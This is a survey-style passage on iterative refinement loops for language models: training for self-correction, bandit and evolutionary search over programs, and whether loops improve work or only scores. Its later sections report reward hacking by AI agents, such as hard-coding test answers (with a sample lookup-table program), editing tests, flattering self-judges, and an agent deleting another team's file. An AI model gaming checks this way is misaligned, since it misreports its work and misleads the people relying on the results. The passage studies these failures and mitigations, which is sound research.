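Imitation worked much less well for Gehring and colleagues than for Zheng and colleagues. Fine-tuning the 70B model on its own successful trajectories left its success rate in the loop about the same, at 27.2% compared with 27.5% before. Gehring and colleagues collected these trajectories from an ordinary loop without planning prompts, and they tested at a temperature of 0.2, where the original model was already stronger. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

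### When repeating the first answer pays

Test results show a model that it has to change something. Without feedback, a model may revise a correct answer into a wrong one, so training can reward leaving the first attempt alone. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics problems. After the model's first answer, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any error.

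They first tried two kinds of imitation. STaR trains on the model's own trajectories in which it corrected a wrong answer, while Pair-SFT trains on wrong answers paired with separate correct ones. They also tested versions with added examples in which both answers were correct. The table gives percentages of all problems.

| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
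|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with correct pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with correct pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The untrained model would have scored 11.2 points higher on its second answer if it had repeated its first. Pair-SFT raised that score mainly by stopping the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, since the model corrected only slightly more wrong answers than before. With the correct pairs added to training, the model changed no answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

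Kumar and colleagues also measured the edit distance between the two responses, divided by their combined length. The untrained model sometimes made large edits, while the models trained by imitation often made none. Yet the model trained with STaR changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, on 25% of the problems. In mathematics, a small edit can change the final number, so a low edit distance does not mean the answer stayed the same.

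Ordinary reinforcement learning can lead to the same result, because a model rewarded only for correct answers can improve its first answer and then copy it. Imitating a fixed set of corrections has another problem, because the model's mistakes change as it learns. During such training, the model got better at correcting its original version's mistakes but worse at correcting the new mistakes it was making.

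Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards a correct second answer while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model, so the model can't succeed by improving its first answer alone. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus for progress from the first to the second. On the mathematics problems, SCoRe improved the effect of revision by 15.6 points, turning a loss of 11.2 points into a gain of about 4.4. On HumanEval, where they used Gemini 1.0 Pro, it improved the effect by 9.1 points.

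### Training on written feedback

By 2026, several groups were also training models on written feedback, which contains more information than a reward.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers models that receive comments during training but not in use. The researchers found that ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning improved the second attempt but hardly improved the first. They therefore train the model to produce the second attempt, written after the comment, from the original prompt alone.

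The training method reinforces each second attempt according to how its reward compares with the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, and that two of eight first attempts and all eight second attempts are correct. Each second attempt then scores 0.75 above the first-attempt average of 0.25, so the model learns to start with a solution that it could previously reach only with help. If the second attempts were compared with their own average instead, none would score above it, and the model would learn nothing.

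In another method, Song and colleagues train the model to predict the comment. Both methods beat standard single-turn training on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. They reduce the need for a second attempt, but the results don't show whether the model would vary its answers when the first one still fails.

A related approach uses the model as its own teacher. *MulFeRL* (2026) describes one such method, SDPO, in which a copy of the model receives the feedback. The student model doesn't receive it, but learns to match the copy's probability for each token.

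The information given to the teacher can determine whether this works. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a complete successful demonstration at every turn of a tool-using task. Training then made the agent worse than the untrained model, because the teacher rewarded it for copying the demonstration's actions even where they did not fit the agent's situation. Copying from the prompt can therefore harm a model during training as well as in use. Their alternative, HINT, gives the teacher a short comment on what went wrong at each turn, without the actions that followed.

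*FBOS-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) jointly trains a model to solve problems and to revise its work from comments. For each problem, the model makes eight first attempts, a rule-based checker comments on each, and the model writes eight revisions of each attempt. One update uses all 72 answers to improve the model's answers to the original prompt. A second update uses only the 64 revisions to improve its responses to comments.

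They compared this method with GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On TravelPlanner, which tests trip planning under many constraints, their method had a success rate of 68.7% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 65.2% for GRPO. With Qwen3 14B, the rates were 87.4% and 84.2%. Both methods used the same number of attempts in training, and the advantage over GRPO was larger on harder trips. Removing either of the method's updates lowered the results for Qwen3 14B. GRPO still did worse with both models when it was given an extra update.

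FBOS-RL also kept the model's entropy higher than GRPO did throughout training. By the collision bound, higher entropy lowers the minimum amount of repetition. But Zhang and colleagues measured entropy as the model wrote, so their measure also includes variation in how the model words the same plan. Counting how often a revision repeats the failed plan would show more directly whether the trained model explores.

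## How can a loop be made to search more widely?

An ordinary refinement loop always revises its latest attempt. The harness can instead keep every attempt and, after each failure, choose which one to revise or start over from the original prompt. This moves the decision to start over from the model to the harness, which matters because models often made it badly in Self-Redraft.

Long chains of revisions soon stop producing anything new. Tanaka and Sato (2026), in *Understanding Scattered Forest Search*, ran GPT-4o mini through up to 15 successive revisions and checked whether each program had appeared earlier in the trajectory. They fitted the curve

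q = 1 − exp(−τt)

where q is the chance that program number t is a repeat. Their estimates of τ were about 0.15 for HumanEval and 0.10 for CodeContests. According to the curve, the fifth program is a repeat 53% of the time on HumanEval and 40% on CodeContests, and the fifteenth 89% and 78% of the time.

### Choosing which program to revise

*Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces REx, a method that treats choosing which program to revise next as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines ("arms") with unknown odds and must divide a budget between the machine that looks best and those that are still uncertain. In REx, each program is an arm, and revising it is a pull. The reward is 1 if the new program meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Each failed revision also adds the new program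 to the pool as another arm.

REx picks an arm by Thompson sampling. It represents its belief about each program as a probability distribution, draws a random number from each distribution and revises the program with the highest draw. The distribution is

θ ~ Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

Here θ is the chance that a revision of this program succeeds, h is the share of tests the program passes, and N is the number of failed revisions so far. The constant C sets how much weight the test results carry, and 20 worked well on the harder benchmarks. A Beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1, and its mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both:

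mean = (1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N)

(The paper prints 2C in the denominator of the mean, which does not follow from its own distribution.)

Suppose C is 20, one program passes 80% of its tests, and another passes 40%. The weaker program, which has not been revised yet, has the distribution Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 0.41. The table shows what happens as revisions of the stronger program keep failing.

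| Failed revisions of the 80% program | Its distribution | Its mean | Chance that the 40% program has the higher draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 | 0.5% |
| 10 | Beta(17, 15) | 0.53 | 18% |
| 20 | Beta(17, 25) | 0.40 | About 50% |

These means are useful for ranking programs, but they are not realistic forecasts. A program that passes 80% of its tests rarely has a 77% chance of being one revision away from correct.

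Starting again is also an arm, which REx represents as an empty program with the distribution Beta(1, 1 + N). In the coin example, the patched program passes two of the three tests, so its mean is 0.65. The loop has already made one fresh start, which failed, so the mean for another is 1/3. The patched program's mean would fall that low only after 21 failed revisions. But the distribution for a fresh start is very wide, and its draw is higher than the patched program's 13% of the time even before any of those revisions has failed. The loop can therefore try a new method long before the means favour one.

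Tang and colleagues tested REx with GPT-4 on programming problems from APPS, 40 visual puzzles from the ARC collection, and 38 tasks that ask for a loop invariant. A loop invariant is a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop and is used to prove a program correct. They compared REx with three fixed rules: always revise the best program, expand the tree of revisions level by level, or revise a fixed number of starting programs in turn.

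REx needed about half as many model calls as the other rules on the hardest APPS problems, between a half and a fifth as many on loop invariants, and slightly fewer on ARC. It did not reduce the number of calls on the introductory APPS problems. On loop invariants it solved 73.7% of the tasks, compared with 60.5% for the best specialised solver. When many calls were allowed, it usually solved only modestly more problems than the other rules.

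All four rules used the same model and the same kind of revision, so the savings come from better choices of which program to revise. But test results are a limited guide, because a program with the wrong method can pass many tests, as the patched coin program does. REx can detect this only by using revisions on that program.

### Choosing the prompt

A bandit can also choose how to ask for the revision. Ishikawa, Loyola and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB*, treat each revision prompt as an arm and assume that a prompt becomes less useful every time the loop repeats it:

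r = μ · exp(−N·f)

where r is the expected reward, μ is its starting value, N is the number of earlier uses and f is the rate of decay. If a prompt starts at 0.6 and f is 0.3, three uses bring it down to 0.24, and an unused prompt worth 0.4 becomes the better choice. The method also adds a bonus for prompts whose value is uncertain.

On grade-school mathematics with GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to six steps, this method solved 79.0% of problems, compared with 68.7% for Self-Refine and 53.0% for REx. With GPT-4o, Self-Refine did slightly better (91.3% against 90.0%).

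Modelling decay explains little of the gain. Two versions of the method differed only in whether they modelled decay, and they scored 34.0% and 32.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, well within the variation between runs. With GPT-4o, choosing prompts at random scored higher than either. The source of the prompts made the difference. These two versions created new prompts by mutating and combining old ones, while the full method had the model write a new prompt in response to feedback on its last answer.

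The baselines are also suspiciously low. Given one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved only 53.7% of the problems, although the older GPT-4 solved 92.9% of the same kind of problem in the Self-Refine experiments. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repairing badly formatted answers.

### Varying the starting points and directions

If a model's revisions all resemble one another, a better choice of which program to revise won't help much. Scattered Forest Search, from Light, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SFS*, tries to make the new programs themselves more varied. It has three parts:

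- Foresting starts the search from several programs instead of one.
- Scattering varies the prompt. Before each revision, the model lists several possible changes in words, and the harness asks it to carry out one of them. The starting programs can also come from different instructions, such as to prioritise speed or readability.
- Scouting records which changes helped or hurt and adds these lessons to later prompts in every branch.

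To choose a direction, the harness adds a bonus for neglected options to each direction's estimated value:

score = Q + c · √(ln n_total / n)

Q is a direction's value, estimated from test results, n is the number of times the search has tried that direction, n_total is the total number of tries across all directions from the same program, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c is 1, one direction has a value of 0.8 after eight tries, and another has 0.6 after two. Their scores are 1.34 and 1.67, so the search tries the second direction next.

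In the clearest test of variety, Light and colleagues drew ten programs per HumanEval problem from GPT-3.5 Turbo, without revising any of them, and changed only the text before the request. "Found" is the percentage of problems for which at least one of the ten programs was correct, and "submitted" is the percentage for which the program chosen for submission was correct.

| Added text | Similarity between programs | Found | Submitted |
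|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 75.0 | 72.5 |
| Lines from a nonsense poem | 0.84 | 81.9 | 74.4 |
| A coding style | 0.75 | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| A programmer's personality | 0.83 | 87.5 | 81.9 |

Adding lines from "Jabberwocky" helped the model find correct programs for about 11 more problems, even though the lines contain no advice about programming. The average program passed slightly fewer validation tests with the added text, so the gain comes from variety rather than better individual programs. But the baseline was easy to beat because its ten plain samples were so alike, with a similarity of 0.94, and raising the temperature might have closed part of the gap.

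The full search also beat other methods when each method could write ten programs. The last three rows each show the search with a different part removed. Similarity is the average cosine between embeddings from CodeBERT, a model trained on code, and it is close to 1 for every method.

| Method | Similarity | Found | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.9983 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| Ordinary refinement loop | 0.9992 | 83.1 | 68.1 |
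| Tree search | 0.9998 | 76.9 | 75.6 |
| Scattered Forest Search | 0.9945 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Without scattering | 0.9982 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Without foresting | 0.9982 | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| Without scouting | 0.9942 | 86.3 | 81.9 |

Removing scattering reduced the share of problems with a correct program the most, by 10.9 points, which Light and colleagues take as evidence that diversity helps. But removing foresting made the programs just as similar and reduced that share by only 2.7 points, so diversity may not explain the whole effect. Scattering also has the model work through possible repairs before it writes code, which may help in its own right, as planning prompts did for Llama 3.1 70B. The ordinary loop found more correct programs than independent sampling even though its programs were less varied, so feedback must also have helped.

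### Finding a correct program and choosing it

The ordinary loop found a correct program for 83.1% of the problems but submitted one for only 68.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the validation tests itself, and many were wrong.

On APPS the loss was larger. Scattered Forest Search found correct programs for 32.5% of 200 problems and independent sampling for 23.0%, a lead of 19 problems. When the model's own tests were used to choose among the programs, the lead shrank to two problems (20.5% against 19.5%).

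Better tests recover much of this loss. When Light and colleagues gave the search all of HumanEval's real tests, it submitted a correct program for 89.0% of problems, up from 82.5%. The share of problems for which it found a correct program rose less, from 89.0% to 90.2%, so most of the improvement came from choosing better among the programs it found. A loop without reliable tests may therefore gain more from a better way to choose among its attempts than from more varied attempts.

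### How deep the search needs to go

Tanaka and Sato examined where Scattered Forest Search finds its solutions. They ran it with GPT-4o mini, using five starting programs and up to 11 revisions. Their figures allow a rough breakdown of the problems solved, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | First program | Other four starting programs | Revisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.1 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 95.0 |
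| MBPP | 77.6 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 86.7 |
| APPS | 25.0 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 39.5 |
| CodeContests | 7.9 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 18.8 |

Most solutions were among the starting programs, mainly because the first program was often correct. Revisions added more solutions than the other starting programs did, but there were also more revisions. Per program, revisions and extra starting programs contributed about equally on CodeContests, while extra starting programs contributed slightly more on APPS.

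Almost every successful revision was made directly to a starting program. Revisions of revisions produced none of the first solutions on three of the benchmarks and 1.2% of them on MBPP. But the search made only 11 revisions across five starting programs, which left little room for longer chains of revisions.

This led Tanaka and Sato to a simpler method, Iterative Refinement of Repair Instructions (IRRI). After each failure, IRRI improves the repair instruction and applies it to one of the five starting programs, which stay fixed, rather than to a revision. It performed about as well as Scattered Forest Search and used 6% fewer tokens on APPS. For short searches, then, returning to an earlier program works about as well as building on the latest one, and it avoids the long chains in which repeats accumulate.

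### Keeping a population

Evolutionary systems extend these ideas to hundreds or thousands of attempts. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025). According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator.

If only the highest-scoring programs survived, the population would soon consist of variants of one of them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two safeguards against this. An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately. MAP-Elites sorts programs by traits such as length or complexity and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program competes only with other short programs.

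Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, built an open-source successor that uses islands and also limits how often the same program becomes a parent. In one of its settings, the chance of selecting a program is proportional to

w = s / (1 + N)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the program's score and N is the number of offspring it already has. A strong program with s = 0.9 and eight offspring has a weight of 0.1. A median program always has s = 0.5, so if it has no offspring its weight is 0.5 and the system selects it five times as often. Unlike REx, this rule counts all offspring, including successful ones.

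ShinkaEvolve also rejects near-duplicates before running them. It computes an embedding for each new program and compares it with those of the other programs on the same island. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a second model judges whether the program is meaningfully different. This can catch renamed copies, which blocking repeated strings would miss. The threshold has to suit the embedding model. With the CodeBERT embeddings that Light and colleagues used, the average similarity was above 0.99 for every method, so a threshold of 0.95 would send nearly every program to the second model.

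Using about 150 programs, ShinkaEvolve found a slightly better way than AlphaEvolve's to pack 26 circles into a square, raising the sum of the radii from 2.63586 to 2.63598. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which beat ShinkaEvolve and the similar system OpenEvolve on six of nine problems at matched budgets. Such a win shows that one evolutionary design is better than another, but it doesn't show whether a method without evolution would have done as well.

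### A model as the judge

These systems need a program that can score every attempt. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced that program with a model. Their system, MADE, breaks an instruction into specific requirements, such as a chart having a title. GPT-4o marks each requirement as met or not and writes comments on what to fix. An attempt's score is the share of requirements met. The system keeps the best attempts, and a smaller model revises them using the comments.

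In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, three rounds of evolution with a population of four raised the share of software requirements met from 48.5% to 61.9%. The abstract reports a larger rise, from 39.9%, but that starting figure is a different system's score. The number of fully completed tasks fell from two to one, and the average cost rose from $0.07 to $0.28. Zhao and colleagues did not compare this with spending $0.28 on more first attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation alone.

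An experiment with chart drawing isolated the effect of the comments. A single attempt scored 46.2 out of 100, evolution with scores alone reached 54.3, and evolution with scores and comments reached 59.9. The comments account for about 40% of the gain, and the rest comes from some mixture of selection, variety and extra attempts. The full system cost about 17 times as much as the single attempt.

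The judge was consistent when it rated the same charts repeatedly at a high temperature, with agreement between single ratings of 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, and the chart scores came from a model judge.

### Independent sampling at equal cost

A fair comparison of evolutionary search with independent sampling has to count tokens as well as attempts, because an evolutionary prompt also includes the program to be modified and often several others. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured token use in 600 logged runs with GPT-5 mini. An evolutionary attempt used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens and an independent sample between 4,000 and 6,000, so one evolutionary attempt used about as many tokens as six samples.

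They then gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed programs that had gamed the score. They tested three evolutionary systems on five tasks, for 15 system-task pairs. In 12 pairs, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than independent sampling's, and in one of those 12 it was slightly lower. In the other three, it was 23% to 28% higher. All three were on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

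Evolution's average lead over independent sampling was only 9% even with equal numbers of attempts, which gave evolution about six times the computation. Equal tokens reduced the lead to 7%, so token counting was not the main reason it was small. On four of the five tasks, independent sampling was already close, and neither the extra computation nor the selection of parents added much. The comparison may understate what evolution can do with a larger budget, because its scores were still rising at the cut-off while those of independent sampling had nearly levelled off. A few per cent can also matter a great deal when the aim is to break a record.

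*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a clearer advantage for evolution on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity. With 64 attempts per run from Claude Haiku 4.5, all three evolutionary variants kept improving, while prompting alone, which draws independent samples, gained little after the first few. The comparison matched attempts but not tokens, so evolution probably used more computation. Still, drawing more independent samples may not help if they have stopped improving.

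Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared methods at equal cost instead, spending $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. They used Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. Sequential conditioned sampling draws a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and draws another batch.

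In two of the matches, every method reached the same value, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The sequential method's result is still informative because the method never selects programs by their score. Showing the model a varied set of earlier programs seems to help even when they are not the best ones, so careful selection of parents may contribute less than the designers of these systems assume.

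The Heilbronn problem stood out here too. The sequential method scored 9% higher than independent sampling, and ShinkaEvolve scored 7% higher. Oved and colleagues explain that on this problem, further edits to a good arrangement keep improving it. Independent sampling cannot provide this benefit of exploitation, however many programs it draws.

Gideoni and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the problem. For an inequality from mathematical analysis, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the comparison had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. Independent sampling, the sequential method and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. None of them could have made that change itself, because each searched only within the formulation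 people gave it.

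## Does the loop improve the work or only its score?

A refinement loop can improve the work, but in several experiments the score rose further than the work improved. Although the model's weights stay fixed, the loop favours whatever its feedback measures, because the feedback steers each new attempt towards a better score and the harness stops at a passing attempt or keeps the highest-scoring one. If the score misses part of what the user wants, the loop can end with an attempt that exploits the omission. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning.

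### A program that stores the answers

In the coin task, the three public tests use coins worth 1, 3 and 4, and the expected outputs for the amounts 6, 8 and 10 are 2, 2 and 3. Once the feedback has revealed those outputs, the model can pass all three tests with this program:

```
def fewest_coins(coins, amount):
    return {6: 2, 8: 2, 10: 3}[amount]
```

The program looks up the amount in a table of stored answers and ignores the coins. If a private test uses coins worth 1, 2 and 5 and the amount 10, the right answer is two coins (5 + 5), but the program returns 3. For the amount 12 it crashes.

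The expected outputs reveal much more than a pass-or-fail verdict does. Suppose each of the three outputs is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Revealing all three provides 3 × log₂ 10, or about 10 bits of information. A verdict on the whole program provides at most one bit per turn. Because the loop stops at the first pass, ten turns can produce only 11 different sequences of verdicts, which provide at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

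A model guessing the outputs from such verdicts would have 1,000 combinations to try. With a separate verdict for each test, it would need at most ten attempts, because it could try a new number for every unsolved test each time. Hiding the outputs of small tests protects them less than this suggests, because a model can calculate them itself, for example by adding 4 + 3 + 3 to get 10.

Expected outputs also help with an honest repair. From "Expected 3, got 4", the model can infer that a better combination exists, and looking for it can expose the flaw in the largest-first rule. But the stored-answers program needs only that 3. The intermediate values in a debugger trace can help with an honest repair too, but they are useless for a program that only stores outputs. The kind of detail in the feedback may therefore matter more for reward hacking than the amount.

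### Essays that the judge overrated

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in an early experiment on writing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revised 23 college application essays, with the same model acting as both judge and author. The model graded each essay from 1 to 10 on a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style, suggested improvements, and then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, people with a background in the humanities graded every version using the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and none of them saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

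With GPT-3.5, the judge's grades climbed well above the human grades, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar. GPT-4 also graded its essays too generously, but the human grades rose in the later rounds, so the loop did improve the essays.

To find the cause, Pan and colleagues varied whether the author and the judge were each given one or three earlier rounds. GPT-3.5's grades diverged clearly from the human grades when both roles had the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. The gap was not statistically significant when one role had more rounds than the other. Grades from a separate GPT-3.5 judge that was given only one essay at a time also stayed close to the human grades.

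The shared dialogue seems to matter more than the shared model, perhaps because the judge gives higher scores when the author follows its suggestions. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the separate judge was the same model too. However, the experiment never paired two different models, and with 23 essays per setting, a gap that is not significant may still be real.

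One of the published GPT-3.5 trajectories shows how unstable the grades were. In the second revision, the author mostly changed wording and added two sentences about leadership at the end, and the judge raised the grade for depth from 7 to 9. The judge offered only praise, so the author returned the essay unchanged. The judge then lowered the grade for detail from 9 to 7.

More recent agents have shown the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that raised its score from a model judge by changing wording without changing the substance. The judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 examples used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 software repositories.

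### Agents that pass tests without doing the task

It is hard to tell from a passing program alone whether an agent cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved this by changing the tests to contradict the written task. They told the agents to follow the written task, so an agent could pass only by violating that instruction. One version of the benchmark changes one expected output, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

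On tasks built from 349 real software issues, GPT-5 passed 76% when the tests' expected output had been changed and 54% when the tests were contradictory. On contest-style problems with a changed expected output, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote special cases for the tested inputs.

Zhong and colleagues also compared allowing one submission with allowing several, with feedback on the failures. Averaged over all models, the pass rate on ordinary software issues rose from 80% to 83% with several submissions and feedback, and the cheating rate on issues with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. Issues with contradictory tests can't be passed honestly, so these results don't show that a loop produces more cheating than honest work. Some of the 83% may also be cheating, because the agents could see and edit the ordinary tests too. The comparison changed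 the feedback and the number of attempts together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

Several changes to the harness or the prompt reduced cheating:

- Hiding the tests brought it close to zero but also lowered success on ordinary tasks.
- Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary success and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write special cases.
- A strict instruction to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on contest problems with contradictory tests.
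- An option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on software issues from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The last result matters for loop design, because an ordinary refinement loop gives the model no way to finish early except by passing.

By late 2026, the best models rarely cheated in at least one set of tests. In December, the safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

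The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the best models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the worst is far too large to be chance. These scores compare different models, not different feedback loops, so they don't show whether cheating becomes more common with more attempts or more detailed feedback.

### More detail brought true and false repairs

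Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) varied the feedback in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o fix 449 software issues, with each model using tests it had generated from the issue descriptions. If a fix failed its generated test, a loop of up to 15 rounds revised the code or the test. Hidden tests were used to check whether each fix was correct.

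The table covers the fixes that passed the generated test only after the loop. "Hints" are extra information, such as the line that probably contains the fault.

| Model | Feedback | Passed generated test | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test and hints | 22 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pass or fail, with hints | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pass or fail only | 14 | 6 | 8 |
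| GPT-4o | Test and hints | 22 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Pass or fail, with hints | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | Pass or fail only | 16 | 5 | 11 |

With the fullest feedback, Claude made two more correct fixes and six more false ones than it did with a bare verdict. GPT-4o made four more correct fixes and two more false ones. These counts are too small to show whether fuller feedback adds more correct fixes or more false ones.

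The loop also helped less than it appears to from the table. One of Claude's eight correct fixes was correct before the loop, and the loop broke two others, so the net gain was five.

A model can produce a false fix without deliberately cheating. Many of the generated tests were probably too narrow or wrong, and a model that relies on such a test will fit its code to it. When Ahmed and colleagues put the hidden tests into the loop, only 5.8% of Claude's passing fixes were false, compared with 11.3% of GPT-4o's. These fixes were false because they broke something that had worked before.

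### Why later passes are less reliable

Before the loop, 22% of Claude's passing fixes were false, compared with 64% of the fixes that passed only after the loop. Part of this difference would arise even if the model ignored the feedback, because it solves the easy tasks first.

Suppose half of 100 problems are easy and half are hard. Each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on an easy problem and a 1% chance on a hard one. On either kind, an attempt also has a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the public tests. If the harness draws independent attempts until one passes, the average results are as follows.

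| Limit on attempts | Correct submissions | False passes | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 5.0 | 16% |
| 4 | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 49.3 | 23.8 | 33% |
| 50 | 53.4 | 44.3 | 45% |

After four attempts, most easy problems have a passing program. Nearly all later passes come from hard problems, where a false pass is five times as likely as a correct one. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the best limit here is four attempts, even if attempts cost nothing.

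*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reaches a similar result for real models. It estimates that the best number of attempts is three or fewer, even ignoring the cost of computation. When the penalty for a false pass was ten times the value of a correct program, the best number was zero for almost all the models. Both calculations concern independent sampling. A refinement loop could do better if its feedback leads to real repairs, or worse if the feedback mainly helps the model fit the tests.

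### Does a wider search find more flaws?

A wider search can find better solutions, but it can also find more ways to exploit the score. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested this on 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. Visible tests check each feature separately, and held-out tests check whether the features work together. The gap between the two pass rates is their measure of reward hacking:

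Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

One experiment combined three coding agents with three search strategies: a tree search, a strategy that always revised the latest program, and one that revised a single sequence of programs but kept the program with the best visible score. Nearly every combination came close to a perfect visible score, but the held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's held-out score was 43 to 48 points below its visible score whichever strategy it used. The tree search gave Codex its best held-out score but gave OpenCode its largest gap between the two scores, so branching out had no consistent effect on the problem.

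Longer searches did not close the gap between the visible and held-out scores, and in several settings they widened it. The work can still improve as the gap widens. For example, if the visible score rises from 60% to 95% and the held-out score from 50% to 70%, the gap grows from 10 to 25 points.

The gap also includes honest failures, since an agent may be unable to make all the features work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the same point about hidden tests in general, and counts a program as a hack only if a model that inspects the code finds signs of one. Some cases in SpecBench were clearly hacks, such as one agent's "compiler", which was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, a much larger version of the coin lookup.

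Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench but generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench. This is probably because a strong model can often solve SpecBench's ordinary tasks honestly, whereas ImpossibleBench's tasks can only be passed by cheating.

Larger edits seem to lead to more reward hacking. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that models exploited the score more often, and in subtler ways, when they could rewrite a whole file than when they could edit only part of it. But a full rewrite also lets the model change the code that enforces the rules, so greater exploration may not be the cause. Restricting edits to the part that needs improving would protect that code and still leave room for a new method.

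A model may need to explore to find a flaw, but after that it tends to exploit it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten word games in a row, remembered the earlier ones and had access to a planted shortcut. Three of the five models used the shortcut, often only after several games, and once they had used it, they almost always did so again. More exploration could help such a model return to honest play, but only if the score favored honest play.

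In a population search, a single program that exploits the evaluator can displace genuine solutions. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a run whose best program at iteration 1,073 was genuine. By iteration 1,264, a program that exploited a gap in the evaluator had replaced it, and the researchers had to go back to the earlier one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains how such a program can become the parent of many others and spread the exploit through the population. Its system has a second agent inspect each high-scoring program and bars suspected hacks from becoming parents.

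Checking experiments for known loopholes in advance is not enough to prevent reward hacking. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve users had an agent do this before each search, but reward hacks remained common.

None of these studies varied how much successive attempts differed while keeping the budget, feedback and permitted edits the same. They show that search can find flaws in a score, but not whether exploration finds them faster than the same number of small edits.

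### Checks from outside the loop

Held-out tests would catch the stored-answers program, but they reveal only the faults they cover. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), 644 fixes passed the functional tests, and 221 of them (34.3%) failed a second set of tests based on requirements from code review.

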